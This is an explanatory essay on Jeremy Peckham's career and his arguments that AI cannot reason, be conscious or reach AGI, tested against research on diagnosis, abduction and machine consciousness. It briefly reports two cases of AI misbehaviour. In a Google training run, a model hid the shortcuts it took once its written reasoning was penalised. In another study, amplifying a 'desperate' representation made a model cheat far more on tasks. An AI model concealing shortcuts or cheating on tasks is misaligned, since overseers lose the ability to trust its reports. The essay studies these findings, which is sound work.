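# Jeremy Peckham on artificial general intelligence, machine consciousness and transhumanism

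## Who is Jeremy Peckham, and what have they written about AI?

Jeremy Peckham is a British technology entrepreneur and an evangelical Christian critic of artificial intelligence. Peckham directed a European research project on computers that could hold a conversation over the telephone from 1988 to 1993, and founded a company to sell the technology. Peckham published the book *Masters or Slaves? AI and the Future of Humanity* in 2021 and has continued to write about AI, mostly for Christian readers, including an article on children and chatbots in June 2026.

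In *Chat GPT: made in our image?* (2023), Peckham calls chatbots statistical pattern-matching engines with no intelligence in them. These chatbots run on large language models, networks that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further on feedback. The same article says that Peckham does not believe AI will ever have true intelligence, free thought or consciousness, which here means having subjective experiences. On artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks a human can do, Peckham argues in *Living virtuously with AI chatbots* (2025) that language models are a long way from human abilities and that product launches hinting otherwise are mainly marketing.

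Peckham's views on AI rest on the biblical teaching, set out in *Made in His image* (2023), that humans alone among creatures bear God's likeness (the "image of God", or imago Dei). Peckham judges every use of AI by whether it diminishes that likeness. Peckham sees transhumanism, the movement to use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities beyond their present limits, as the modern faith in progress taken to its extreme. According to *AI, humanity and Christian ministry* (2023), Peckham worries most that people will think machines are clever, whether or not they are.

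The 2025 paper loosely defines AGI as a computer that can perform most of the economically productive tasks a human now performs. This definition doesn't require the computer to experience anything, so AGI in this sense could still be possible even if an argument against conscious machines succeeded. Yet *Made in His image* suggests that whether a person believes humans have a soul will probably decide what they think of the prospects for AGI.

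### From the Royal Aircraft Establishment to Vocalis

Peckham took a first-class degree in applied science and began work as a government scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British state research centre, according to a biography published by FOCL, a Christian leadership forum. Peckham then moved to the software company Logica. By 1988 Peckham was speech and language manager at Logica's Cambridge subsidiary, and Logica had won the lead role in SUNDIAL (Speech Understanding and Dialogue).

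SUNDIAL ran from September 1988 to August 1993 under ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme for information technology. Companies and universities from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden put 170 person-years into it. Peckham's biographies, such as the one on the audiobook site ElevenReader, describe it as a 20-million-euro project, but Tech Monitor reported at the launch that it was expected to receive around £22 million.

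The biographies also mention a management buy-out in 1993 and a stock-market flotation in 1996 but don't name the company, which was Vocalis. Tech Monitor described it as a buy-out of Logica's Voice Systems Division, and a 1997 conference paper, *Exploring the limits of spoken dialogue systems*, gives Vocalis Group plc as Peckham's employer. The company made speech recognition software for telephone networks, banks and call centres, along with an automatic switchboard called Operetta. The flotation raised $7.3 million, and in the year that followed Vocalis lost $3.2 million on revenue of $3.3 million.

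Shares in Vocalis peaked at £5.46, which valued the speech company at £760 million, but it went into administration in August 2003 after cumulative losses of £23 million, as Cope reported in *Vocalis goes under with £1.5m debts* (2003). Its main business sold for a nominal £1. Someone else was chief executive by then, and the biographical notes under Peckham's articles do not go past the flotation. The articles do not connect Peckham's distrust of AI hype to Vocalis, though seeing the company's valuation run so far ahead of its sales may have contributed to it.

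Since Vocalis, Peckham has invested in technology companies, sat on their boards, and served as a church deacon and elder. In 2009 Peckham founded Africa Rural Trainers, which teaches the Bible to pastors in rural Kenya. By October 2025 Peckham was also a commissioner of the AI Faith & Civil Society Commission.

### How SUNDIAL turned a phone call into an answer

Telephone systems of the early 1990s could recognise little more than isolated words or strings of digits. In *A new generation of spoken dialogue systems* (1993), Peckham wrote that SUNDIAL aimed for spontaneous conversation, with prototypes answering questions about flights in English and French and about trains in German and Italian.

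Peckham described the design partway through the project, in *Speech Understanding and Dialogue over the telephone* (1991). One of the paper's sample calls shows the difficulty. A caller asks when a flight from Chicago arrives, and the answer is ten fifteen. The caller then asks whether "one fifteen" is AM or PM. A good reply has to correct the hour as well as answer the question.

Human speech covers frequencies up to about 10,000 hertz, but a telephone line carried only 400 to 3,400, according to *The SUNDIAL Speech Understanding and Dialogue Project* (1993) by Norman Fraser, a colleague of Peckham's at Vocalis. Some of what distinguishes one word from another therefore never reached the computer. The first module compared the remaining signal with hidden Markov models of phoneme-sized pieces of speech. A hidden Markov model treats a speech sound as a short chain of states, with one set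 of probabilities for moving between states and another for the acoustic features that each state produces. Engineers set those probabilities from recordings of many speakers. The recogniser then searched for the sequence of models most likely to have produced the signal, a technique that the 1991 paper calls "acoustic pattern-matching".

The output was a graph of candidate words, each with a start time, an end time and a score. The graph might include both "flight" and "flights". In early tests on Italian telephone speech, with a vocabulary of around a thousand words, the better of two types of model achieved a word accuracy of 75.83 per cent and the other 67.13 per cent. Even with the better model, roughly a quarter of the words were wrong, so the later stages had many errors to correct.

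A parser searched the graph for words that fitted together grammatically. One version started from the words with the best acoustic scores and worked outwards. Parsing relied mostly on written grammar rules, though the team also tried filtering with word-pair statistics. The parser expressed its result in SIL, a formal language for representing meaning that all four national versions shared. This result could leave out politeness and hesitation. If a caller wondered whether someone might possibly be able to say when BA 123 arrived, only the request for an arrival time and the flight number mattered.

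The dialogue manager came next, and SUNDIAL put more weight on it than comparable American projects did. The manager kept a history of the call to work out what "it" or "the flight" referred to. It could check a doubtful word by asking whether the caller had said Berlin, or by repeating "Berlin" and going on to the next question. It also predicted what the caller was likely to say next and sent these predictions to the parser to narrow the search. Once it had enough details, it queried the timetable database. A message generator then built a sentence, with marks for stress and melody, and a synthesiser spoke it.

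Fraser thought no single component had to be excellent, since people mishear each other all the time and recover by asking again. The trials support this fairly well. In one Italian trial, newcomers completed more than 75% of tasks, and in another, members of the project team completed more than 95%. When the first of these systems got stuck, it transferred the caller to a human agent.

A large language model uses one large network instead of dividing the work among separate components. Training sets the network's internal numbers, and the network produces the reply piece by piece. Engineers don't write its grammar or specify a formal language of meaning between the question and the answer. It can respond on almost any subject, whereas SUNDIAL handled flights or trains with a vocabulary of one or two thousand words.

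SUNDIAL read out arrival times from a database, though it could look up the wrong plane if it got the flight number wrong. A language model working alone generates the arrival time in the same way as the rest of the sentence, so it can fluently give a false one. Developers now connect chatbots to outside data to reduce such errors. Peckham acknowledges this in the 2025 paper but replies that it is not foolproof.

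### Does the scepticism come from the engineering?

In SUNDIAL, statistical matching dealt with the sounds, while rules and explicit structures dealt with most of the meaning. An engineer who had worked on such a system might well see a language model as statistical matching without the rules and explicit structures.

That is a reader's inference, though, because Peckham's articles use the career as a credential and do not argue from it. The biographical note under *AI, humanity and Christian ministry* mentions that SUNDIAL broke new ground in AI, and the August 2023 article has a joking aside about its author being a technologist. When that article argues that AI lacks one crucial kind of reasoning, it cites Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* in a footnote and does not mention SUNDIAL.

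The 1991 paper says the dialogue module can "reason about possible next moves" and that another module updates a "belief state". This was engineers' shorthand, but by November 2023 Peckham was warning that developers who talk this way ascribe human characteristics to artefacts.

The project also produced a finding relevant to Peckham's later worries about chatbots. To learn how callers would behave, the SUNDIAL team ran simulations in which a hidden person played the computer, speaking through a device that made the voice sound synthetic. Fraser reports that people who believed they were talking to a machine used fewer words and simpler grammar, much as they might with a foreigner, and almost never talked over it. Peckham argued in 2023 that human relationships are the only model people have for dealing with machines that talk. The simulations partly support this, since callers fell back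 on a manner they would use with another person. But callers also changed their behaviour because they thought no person was there, and a fluent modern chatbot gives people much less reason to do so.

### The book and the later articles

Inter-Varsity Press published *Masters or Slaves?* on 21 January 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the book discusses earlier chatbots and voice assistants. Peckham had given a talk with almost the same title in May 2019.

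Wu's review in the journal *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* and Acatrinei's for AI and Faith outline the twelve chapters of Peckham's *Masters or Slaves?* (2021). In the first chapter, Peckham imagines a family starting the day in a house full of AI. In chapters two and three, he tells the history of computing and AI, disputes the idea that technology is neutral, and turns to the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence transforms human life (in the version of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, humans merge with it). In chapter four, he sets out the image of God, with free will at its centre, and in each of the next six chapters he tests one area of life against it. Chapter five is about handing decisions to algorithms, chapter six about attachment to chatbots and digital assistants, and chapter seven about giving up freedom to states and technology companies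 in return for convenience. Chapter eight is about who is responsible when a self-driving car does harm. Chapter nine covers work and the possibility of a universal basic income, and chapter ten covers video games and virtual reality. The last two chapters offer a Christian response and a manifesto.

On this outline the book is mostly about what AI applications do to the people who use them, and no chapter has machine consciousness as its subject. Readers who want Peckham on language models have to go to the later texts:

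- 2 August 2023: *Chat GPT: made in our image?* opened a series of three articles for Affinity, a British evangelical network. It explains how chatbots work and why their fluency misleads.
- 2023: *AI, humanity and Christian ministry*, for the Jubilee Centre, a Christian think tank, asks what happens when churches hand evangelism or counselling to chatbots.
- 4 November 2023: *Made in His image*, the second Affinity article, deals with the image of God, the soul and the prospects for AGI.
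- 29 March 2024: *Is ChatGPT really your friend?* closed the series. Peckham argues there that technology is never neutral, and that the new government AI safety institutes attend too much to future risks and too little to present ones.
- May 2024: the Christian website Christ Over All ran an excerpt from the book on 13 May. A 74-minute podcast, *Masters or Slaves*, with Daniel Cochrane and David Schrock, followed on 30 May, and a short article by Peckham, *Imitating Christ in an Age of AI*, the next day.
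- October 2025: *Living virtuously with AI chatbots*, in the Cambridge Papers series, applies the book's six areas to chatbots and asks which virtues and vices they encourage.
- 17 June 2026: *Children and AI*, again for Affinity, is about addictive design, flattery by chatbots and the effect of both on learning.

According to a note in one of the articles, *Made in His image*, parts of it come from pages 43 to 65 of the book, but the article does not mark which parts. Its remarks on ChatGPT must be new, though its paragraphs on the soul and AGI could date from either the 2021 book or the 2023 article.

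## Does AI only match patterns, or can it reason?

Peckham argues briefly against machine reasoning in the August 2023 article *Chat GPT: made in our image?*. Peckham calls chatbots "stochastic parrots", a critics' phrase for systems that string words together by probability without grasping what they mean. Human reasoning, Peckham writes, involves deduction, induction and abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that would best explain an observation. Peckham argues that AI lacks abduction because nobody can encode a process that "no one yet has a theory for", and concludes that AI has no intelligence at all.

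The argument about abduction comes from *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Erik Larson, a computer scientist who founded two AI companies. In *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation*, a Mind Matters podcast interview about the book, Larson divides the history of AI into two periods. Until about 2000, programmers mostly wrote rules from which computers deduced conclusions. Since then, they have mostly used induction, giving computers data from which to generalise. Larson argues that induction breaks down on anything new. An observer who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes that rule. People cope with exceptions by guessing at explanations, and Larson says that nobody has any idea how to program that.

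### One cough, three kinds of inference

Suppose a woman goes to the doctor with a dry cough that has lasted three weeks. She has no fever and her chest X-ray is clear. The doctor sees from her notes that she started taking ramipril, a blood-pressure tablet, a month ago, and uses abduction to infer that the tablet may be causing the cough.

The doctor knows about ramipril through induction. Some earlier patients developed a cough on it, so some later ones probably will too. The doctor then uses deduction to find a test. If the tablet alone is causing the cough, the cough should clear up after the patient stops taking it.

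*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, sets out the logical form that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

This leaves out the hard part, which is how the doctor came to think of the tablet when asthma, acid reflux and many other things can also cause a cough. Philosophers don't agree on whether abduction means only thinking up hypotheses or also choosing the best one. So Peckham is about right that nobody has a theory of abduction.

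### Why the lack of a theory settles little

The next step, from "no theory" to "can't encode it", is weak. It holds if a programmer writes every rule in the software. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who admired Larson's book, made that assumption explicit in Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, where he said that somebody must painstakingly program whatever a computer "knows".

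Developers train language models instead of writing rules for them by hand. They start with a network full of arbitrary numbers, have it predict the next piece of a text, measure the error, and adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network writes grammatical English, although no linguist has ever written down a complete grammar of English and no programmer put one in. People similarly guessed at causes long before Peirce described how they did it.

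The lack of a theory of abduction shows only that nobody can program abduction by hand. Finding out whether a trained network can do it requires testing. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show that AI lacks one of three kinds of reasoning, not that it has no intelligence at all.

Dembski had thought AI would never be capable of abduction, but changed position in September 2023, a month after Peckham's article. In Mind Matters' *Inferring the Best Explanation Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Dembski gave ChatGPT a story about a pianist who suddenly has to stop playing in a bar. A friend puts a gun to the pianist's head, and the pianist thanks the friend and carries on. ChatGPT suggested that the pianist had a medical condition that a fright would relieve. Given the one-word hint "hiccups", it explained the whole story. Google's Bard struggled even with the hint. One puzzle is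 weak evidence, especially when it is a variant of a well-known riddle that was probably in the training data, but it persuaded Dembski, who had firmly agreed with Larson.

Larson also makes a partial concession in *After AI*, a later newsletter essay, saying that Anthropic's AI went on to answer the hard language questions that the 2021 book had presented as notorious challenges. Larson finds this disappointing because the method was mostly a great deal of text and computing power, and it taught nobody anything about how people think.

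### Can AI diagnose difficult cases?

Peckham names medical diagnosis as a good example of abduction, so it is a fair test of the claim. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests at realistic prices, and then commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and releases a finding only on request.

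The Microsoft AI researchers recruited 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors were right in 19.9% of cases and spent an average of $2,963 per case. OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of cases but spent an average of $7,850. The team then had o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom kept a ranked list of hypotheses while another argued against the leading one. In one configuration, this system was right in 79.9% of cases at about $2,400 each.

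In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated. On its own, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel took the timing as a sign that the patient had consumed something on the ward, and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted to drinking it, and the cost was $795. The question about hand sanitiser looks very much like the kind of guess that Peckham thinks AI can't make.

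The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, though. All of them were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and the researchers barred them from looking anything up. The exercise also included no healthy patients, so it didn't measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used real patients as well as published cases. They asked two experienced doctors and OpenAI's o1 model to suggest diagnoses at three stages, using the records of 76 people who came to a Boston emergency department. Two other doctors scored the suggestions without being told which came from the AI, and they could almost never tell. On arrival, when the records contained the least information, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67.1%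 of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. By admission to a ward, the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the doctors at 78.9% and 69.7%. The doctors and o1 worked from text alone, whereas a doctor on duty can also see and hear the patient.

In a 2024 article for Christ Over All, Peckham calls neural networks "nothing more than statistical pattern matching processes" and says it isn't surprising that they appear to beat people at some tasks, since a human would need thousands of years to read what they have trained on. Wide reading surely explains part of the lead, but remembering the answers probably doesn't. Brodeur and colleagues tested a model on 143 published cases and found no significant difference between its results on cases that appeared before its training data ended (79.8%) and after (73.5%). Most of the 56 cases Nori and colleagues kept back for a final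 test were also too recent for the models to have seen, and the system did just as well on them.

AI's lead over doctors may extend beyond rare diseases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports on 150 primary-care cases at three levels of complexity. The AI system Doctorina put the right diagnosis first in 83.5% of cases at the first level and 80.0% at the third, while doctors did so in 63.9% and 36.7%. The third-level figures are rough because only 15 cases were at that level.

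A large 2026 study seems to point the other way. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 textbook cases in stages. The models first had to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and they often failed more than 80% of those questions. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the announcement of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. That pattern would fit Peckham's argument well, since listing possible causes is the abductive part of diagnosis.

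But an answer counted as a failure unless it was fully correct, so a model that named every correct condition and one wrong one still failed. The researchers also left the models' reasoning modes off. They give no doctors' scores for comparison, so their result shows that the models' lists were seldom exactly right but not that doctors' lists are better. In the Boston emergency department, the AI had its biggest lead at this same early stage.

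### Where models still reason badly

Direct tests of abduction show larger weaknesses. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 27 sets of problems. On one set of everyday stories, the models averaged 84.5% when they picked the better of the explanations given, and 38.2% when they had to come up with their own.

The same researchers had the models identify the group behind a cyberattack from evidence that arrived in four to six batches. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same culprit after every batch. It went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven runs. A doctor who never revised a first diagnosis would be dangerous, however good those diagnoses were. The eight models did not include the strongest available, and the researchers had turned their reasoning modes off or down to a minimum for this test.

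In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) secretly changed the rules of a formal system, such as a small logical language, and showed models how it behaved before and after. The models could often tell that something had changed but struggled to work out which rule was responsible, particularly when several changes interacted.

The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* pooled published results and found median scores of about 80% on deduction, 42.5% on abduction and 28.8% on induction. Induction came out worst, even though Larson calls modern AI "inductive". His label describes how developers train a network, which turns out to be a poor guide to which problems it can solve. The pooled results come from only three studies, so the exact figures don't mean much.

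Scores are also changing quickly. On a set of long detective puzzles, human solvers average 47% and the best exceed 80%. The best model in that survey, published in April 2026, solved 42.9%. The best model in the November benchmark solved 73.3% of a sample of the same puzzles, though under a different set-up. A system incapable of abduction would not produce these results. Models seem to do it unevenly, and they do it worst when they have to invent a hypothesis or give up an early one.

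### Can a parrot prove a theorem?

In 2023, Peckham described chatbots as generating output "based on what people have already said". Mathematics offers a clean test of this, because nobody has already said the proof of an open problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by September. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

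Larson's own interview suggests that finding a proof is relevant to abduction, although a defender of his might say it isn't, because a finished proof is a chain of deductions. In the interview, Larson recalls that Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, separated ingenuity, which is working out the steps, from insight, which is seeing what is worth thinking about, and thought no mechanical procedure could supply insight. Lean can check the steps of a proof but can't tell anyone which approach to try, whereas OpenAI's models found an approach that worked on a problem that had been open for 35 years.

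Mathematics has an advantage over medicine and law because a program can try many approaches and learn for certain which ones succeed. One of Larson's favourite examples of a discovery not driven by masses of data is Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre even though centuries of data had been fitted to the older model and the new one predicted no better. A proof in Lean is not evidence that AI would make that kind of leap.

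### Truthfulness and explanations

The 2023 article also cites tests in which 18 models were truthful only 25% of the time on average. The figure comes from Stanford's *AI Index 2022*, published eight months before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how truthful the models people use in late 2026 are. Peckham's example from that period still shows how such errors arise. When a user asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a model replied that you get seven years' bad luck. People write that often, so a network that has learned only to predict text will repeat it. Developers train models on human feedback partly to correct such answers, but chatbots still make things up.

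Peckham's claim about explanations has lasted better, although taken literally it is out of date. Peckham argues that humans can say why they reached a conclusion and an AI system can't, which matters a great deal if the conclusion is a diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues had doctors score written reasoning on a ten-point scale designed for clinical notes. An early version of o1, called o1-preview, got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors.

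A model's explanation may be good and still not describe how it reached its answer. Google, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved. Salimi and colleagues likewise treat the reasoning that models write in *AbductionBench* as further output to study rather than a record of what happened inside the model.

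Researchers can also look inside the network. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. So AI can give reasons, contrary to Peckham's claim, but he was right that a doctor can't simply trust them. Doctors' accounts of their own thinking are also imperfect, but a hospital can question a doctor and has long experience of judging the answers.

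### Performance without understanding

Peckham could accept all these results and still say that the machine understands nothing. The 2023 article already calls apparent intelligence "simply a simulation of human creativity". After the hiccups puzzle, a colleague of Dembski's made a similar point about chess. Computers play better than any human, but they do so by searching far more positions than a person could. ChatGPT might likewise be weighing far more hypotheses than anyone can hold in mind. Dembski added that people may be the more impressive reasoners, because they manage with so little information.

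This reply is serious, because two very different processes can produce the same answer, and a test that looks only at answers can't distinguish them. But it would greatly weaken Peckham's original argument, which was that AI lacked an ability, namely abduction, the reasoning doctors use to diagnose. If a machine can diagnose hard cases without understanding them, we can no longer use its lack of understanding to predict what it will fail at. That lack also doesn't rule out AGI, which depends on what tasks a system can do.

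Whether AI understands depends largely on what "understanding" means. If it means coping when a problem changes or new evidence comes in, researchers can test for it, and the results so far are mixed. If it means something inward that would be missing however well the machine performed, the dispute is about consciousness, and no diagnosis or proof by a machine could count against Peckham's view.

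People who build AI also disagree about this. *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel in September 2026 where Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI products at Microsoft, put the probability of AGI at zero and said that models don't do ethical reasoning "the way we do". Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback program at Anthropic, attributed the difference to experience rather than ability, saying that models lack the "continuity of experience" that people bring to every interaction. Archer compared those who forecast superintelligence to physicists of the 1700s who believed their field was nearly finished. That comparison is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about science, including his own that AGI has zero probability.

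## Why does Peckham reject machine consciousness and transhumanist hopes?

Peckham rejects machine consciousness and transhumanist hopes because of his view of what a human being is. In *Made in His image* (2023), he argues that God made humans in his own likeness and gave them souls. Peckham thinks no computer can copy a soul, because a soul isn't physical. In a later article, he argues that technology can't rescue people from death, because death is a consequence of human sin and only Christ can undo it.

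### The image of God

Theologians disagree about what the image of God consists of, and Peckham combines three of their answers.

Many accounts of what it means to be made in God's image focus on human nature, holding that people share some of God's attributes. The early Christian writer Tertullian singled out free will, while Augustine suggested memory, intelligence and will. Reformed theologians have mostly held that when Adam and Eve disobeyed God in the Fall, people lost some of the likeness, such as holiness, but kept their intelligence, affection and freedom to choose. Peckham agrees that the image survived, since God still speaks of humans as made in his image after the Fall.

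Other theologians emphasize humanity's purpose. Ancient kings put up statues to remind people who ruled them, and on this reading humans are God's living statues, appointed to govern creation for him. Still others point to the plural in "let us make man in our image". In their view, God is Father, Son and Holy Spirit in relationship, and he made people to love him and one another.

Peckham thinks these views complement each other, but AI doesn't threaten them equally. He counts the ability to reason among the attributes unique to humanity, so a machine that could reason would be a problem for that part of his account. Reasoning alone wouldn't give the machine a commission from God or a relationship with him.

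### The soul and the neurons

Peckham acknowledges that the Hebrew word for "soul" often just means life or breath, and that Hebrew thought did not separate soul from body. He takes the soul to be the conscious, self-aware inner self. His claim that this self isn't physical rests mainly on Christian tradition, which has usually favoured substance dualism, the view that the soul is a non-physical thing distinct from the body. This view implies that a soul could exist without its body, according to *Soul-Body Dualism and Science* in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology. Peckham gives a biblical example in *The Death of Death by Tech*, published by Christ Over All on 28 January 2025. Jesus told the thief on the cross that they would be in paradise that day, although Jesus's body then lay in a tomb.

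The rival view is that consciousness emerges from the firing of neurons as a child grows up. Peckham objects that this reduces people to their parts. He also thinks it can't explain how consciousness could control the neurons that produce it. If brain cells have already caused a hand to rise, the decision to raise it seems to have no effect.

One reply is that the decision is a pattern of brain activity, so it moves the hand in the ordinary way. Dualists have a worse version of the problem, because they must explain how something with no physical properties can affect a neuron. Elisabeth of Bohemia pressed Descartes on this in 1643, and Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues write in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that nobody has resolved it satisfactorily. But those who think the mind is physical can't explain why any brain activity feels like something. Peckham is close to right when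 he concedes that nobody can yet explain consciousness more coherently than the church fathers did.

### Can a computer have a soul?

Peckham's 2025 article contains only a short version of the argument, that the soul is metaphysical and "therefore can never be replicated in a computer". With the missing steps filled in, it seems to go like this:

1. Consciousness belongs to the soul.
2. The soul is not physical.
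3. Engineers can build or copy only physical things.
4. So engineers can't build or copy a soul.
5. So no computer will ever be conscious.

The last step doesn't follow. Parents can't build a soul either, yet on Peckham's view their children have souls. Dualism is the view that souls exist and are not physical, and it doesn't specify which things have one.

Brian Cutter, a philosopher at Notre Dame who takes dualism seriously, develops this point. In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, he imagines aliens made of green goo who have language, art and governments, and whose nervous systems work roughly like ours. He argues that a dualist would be unreasonable to rule out their having souls, and that an AI system that worked roughly like a human brain would be in much the same position. To treat the two cases differently, the dualist would have to name something souls require that the goo has and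 the computer lacks. Cutter concludes that if humans have souls and someone builds AGI, the chance that some AI systems will have souls is above about 25%, though he doesn't think it is high.

Engineers would not have to create a soul to build such a machine. Cutter quotes Alan Turing's suggestion that people who build thinking machines, like people who have children, would only be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

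Peckham could answer that God has told us he made only humans in his image. That may be a good reason for a Christian to deny that a machine could bear God's image, but not to deny that it could be conscious. Dogs presumably feel pain, though Peckham doesn't think they are made in God's image.

### From the soul to AGI

Peckham is much more cautious about AGI. In 2023 he wrote that substance dualists "will likely find it easier to believe" that nobody can develop AGI, because nobody can define it in order to encode it. This is a prediction about what dualists will believe, and it relies on the same "cannot be encoded" inference that fails for trained networks.

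AGI is also defined only by what a system can do, so the definition doesn't require a soul. A dualist could argue that if the soul helps people think and decide, a machine without one should fail at some tasks. That is a respectable argument, and unlike most claims about souls, it leads to a prediction. But Peckham would have to say in advance which tasks need a soul, and models can now perform his best candidate, abduction, though unevenly.

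Naturalists will reject the argument at the start because they don't think there are non-physical souls, and some Christians will reject it too. Christian Research Institute's *Digital Souls* says that Christians are free to disagree about conscious computers, and that their answer depends on whether they favour dualism or the view that the mind is physical but not reducible to physics.

Peckham himself describes a Christian alternative from the physicist and priest John Polkinghorne, who thinks the soul is a pattern that forms as a person's character, experiences and decisions develop. It isn't naturally immortal and dissolves at death, but God remembers it and reunites it with a body at the resurrection. Peckham doubts that we can grasp what it would mean for God to memorise this pattern, but he doesn't call the view unchristian. Polkinghorne's view makes the claim about computers much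 harder to defend, because a pattern might be copied.

Reviewing *Masters or Slaves?*, Eddy Wu praises Peckham's technical background but says the book looks mostly at AI's effects, without examining what AI is or explaining it in enough detail. Peckham's later articles cover more of how chatbots work, but they still spend far longer on what a human is than on what a machine is. An argument that machines can never be conscious needs an account of both humans and machines.

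### Does human dignity depend on what AI can't do?

In May 2026 an intern at the robotics company Figure AI competed against a humanoid robot at sorting packages for ten hours. The intern sorted 12,924 packages, just 192 more than the robot. Jonathan Barlow, a historical theologian, uses the contest in Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* to argue against measuring people and machines on one scale, because anyone who defends human worth that way has to defend it again whenever the machine improves.

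Barlow thinks Christian critics make this mistake when they try to prove that AI doesn't understand, reason or create. Barlow finds some of those proofs useful, but thinks Christians have a surer basis for human dignity in the image of God, which they see fully in Christ. Angels can reason and speak, yet God became a human rather than an angel.

The theologian Marius Dorobantu reaches a similar position from the history of the doctrine in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He explains that few theologians now identify God's image with a special intellectual ability, because biologists keep finding such abilities in other animals. AI could also challenge the idea that the image lies in governing the earth, since a machine might govern it better. Dorobantu therefore mainly emphasizes loving relationships, and he says it is unwise to declare that machines will never be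 selves.

Dorobantu does expect machines to be bad at such relationships, partly because they would decide everything by cold calculation. That reason looks weaker now. Chandaria and colleagues describe research that found 171 internal representations of emotions in a language model. When the researchers amplified the one for "desperate", the model's rate of cheating on tasks rose from about 5% to about 70%. That isn't cold calculation, though it doesn't show that the model feels desperate. Dorobantu's other reason holds up better: a machine with backup copies risks very little in a relationship, whereas people can get hurt.

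Peckham could give up the claim that machines will never reason or be conscious and keep nearly all of his moral case about how people should use AI, because that case can rest on his belief that humans have a commission from God and exist for relationships.

### What researchers think about AI consciousness

Chandaria and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, don't try to say what consciousness ultimately is. They ask which features of a system go with it. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether the thing that matters is behaviour, computation, the physical causes inside the machine, a living body that has to keep itself going, or that body's dealings with its surroundings. The group treats these as five levels and combines them in a formula:

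P(conscious) = the sum, over the five levels, of P(this level is the one that matters) × P(the system has what this level requires)

A healthy human scores 1.000 and a thermostat 0.000. A fly scores 0.913 because it has a living body and moves about in the world. An optimist who weights each level equally gives current language models 0.397, since they do well on behaviour and computation but fail on the other three levels. A sceptic gives them 0.005. The optimist's score rises to 0.793 if behaviour and computation get most of the weight, and falls to 0.099 if the body and its surroundings do. The researchers chose these inputs as illustrations, so the outputs are not estimates of the odds that a chatbot is conscious. They show that the answer depends as much on which theory a person favours as on how that person interprets the evidence about the models.

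Dualists can also use this method, provided they think, as Cutter does, that souls accompany some discoverable kind of organisation. The researchers also find that general intelligence seems to need many of the computational features they look for. So Peckham may be right to link AGI with consciousness, but that link would make more capable machines better candidates for consciousness.

One can doubt machine consciousness without believing in souls. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. They add that even if the leading systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because these systems work like swarms. They do not rule out artificial consciousness. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) calls it dubious to say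 that of course AI isn't conscious, and equally dubious to say that it probably already is.

Many people share Peckham's doubt that today's chatbots have experiences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the idea that AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. Peckham's claim that machines will never be conscious is much stronger, and the scientific work doesn't support it.

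### The case against transhumanism

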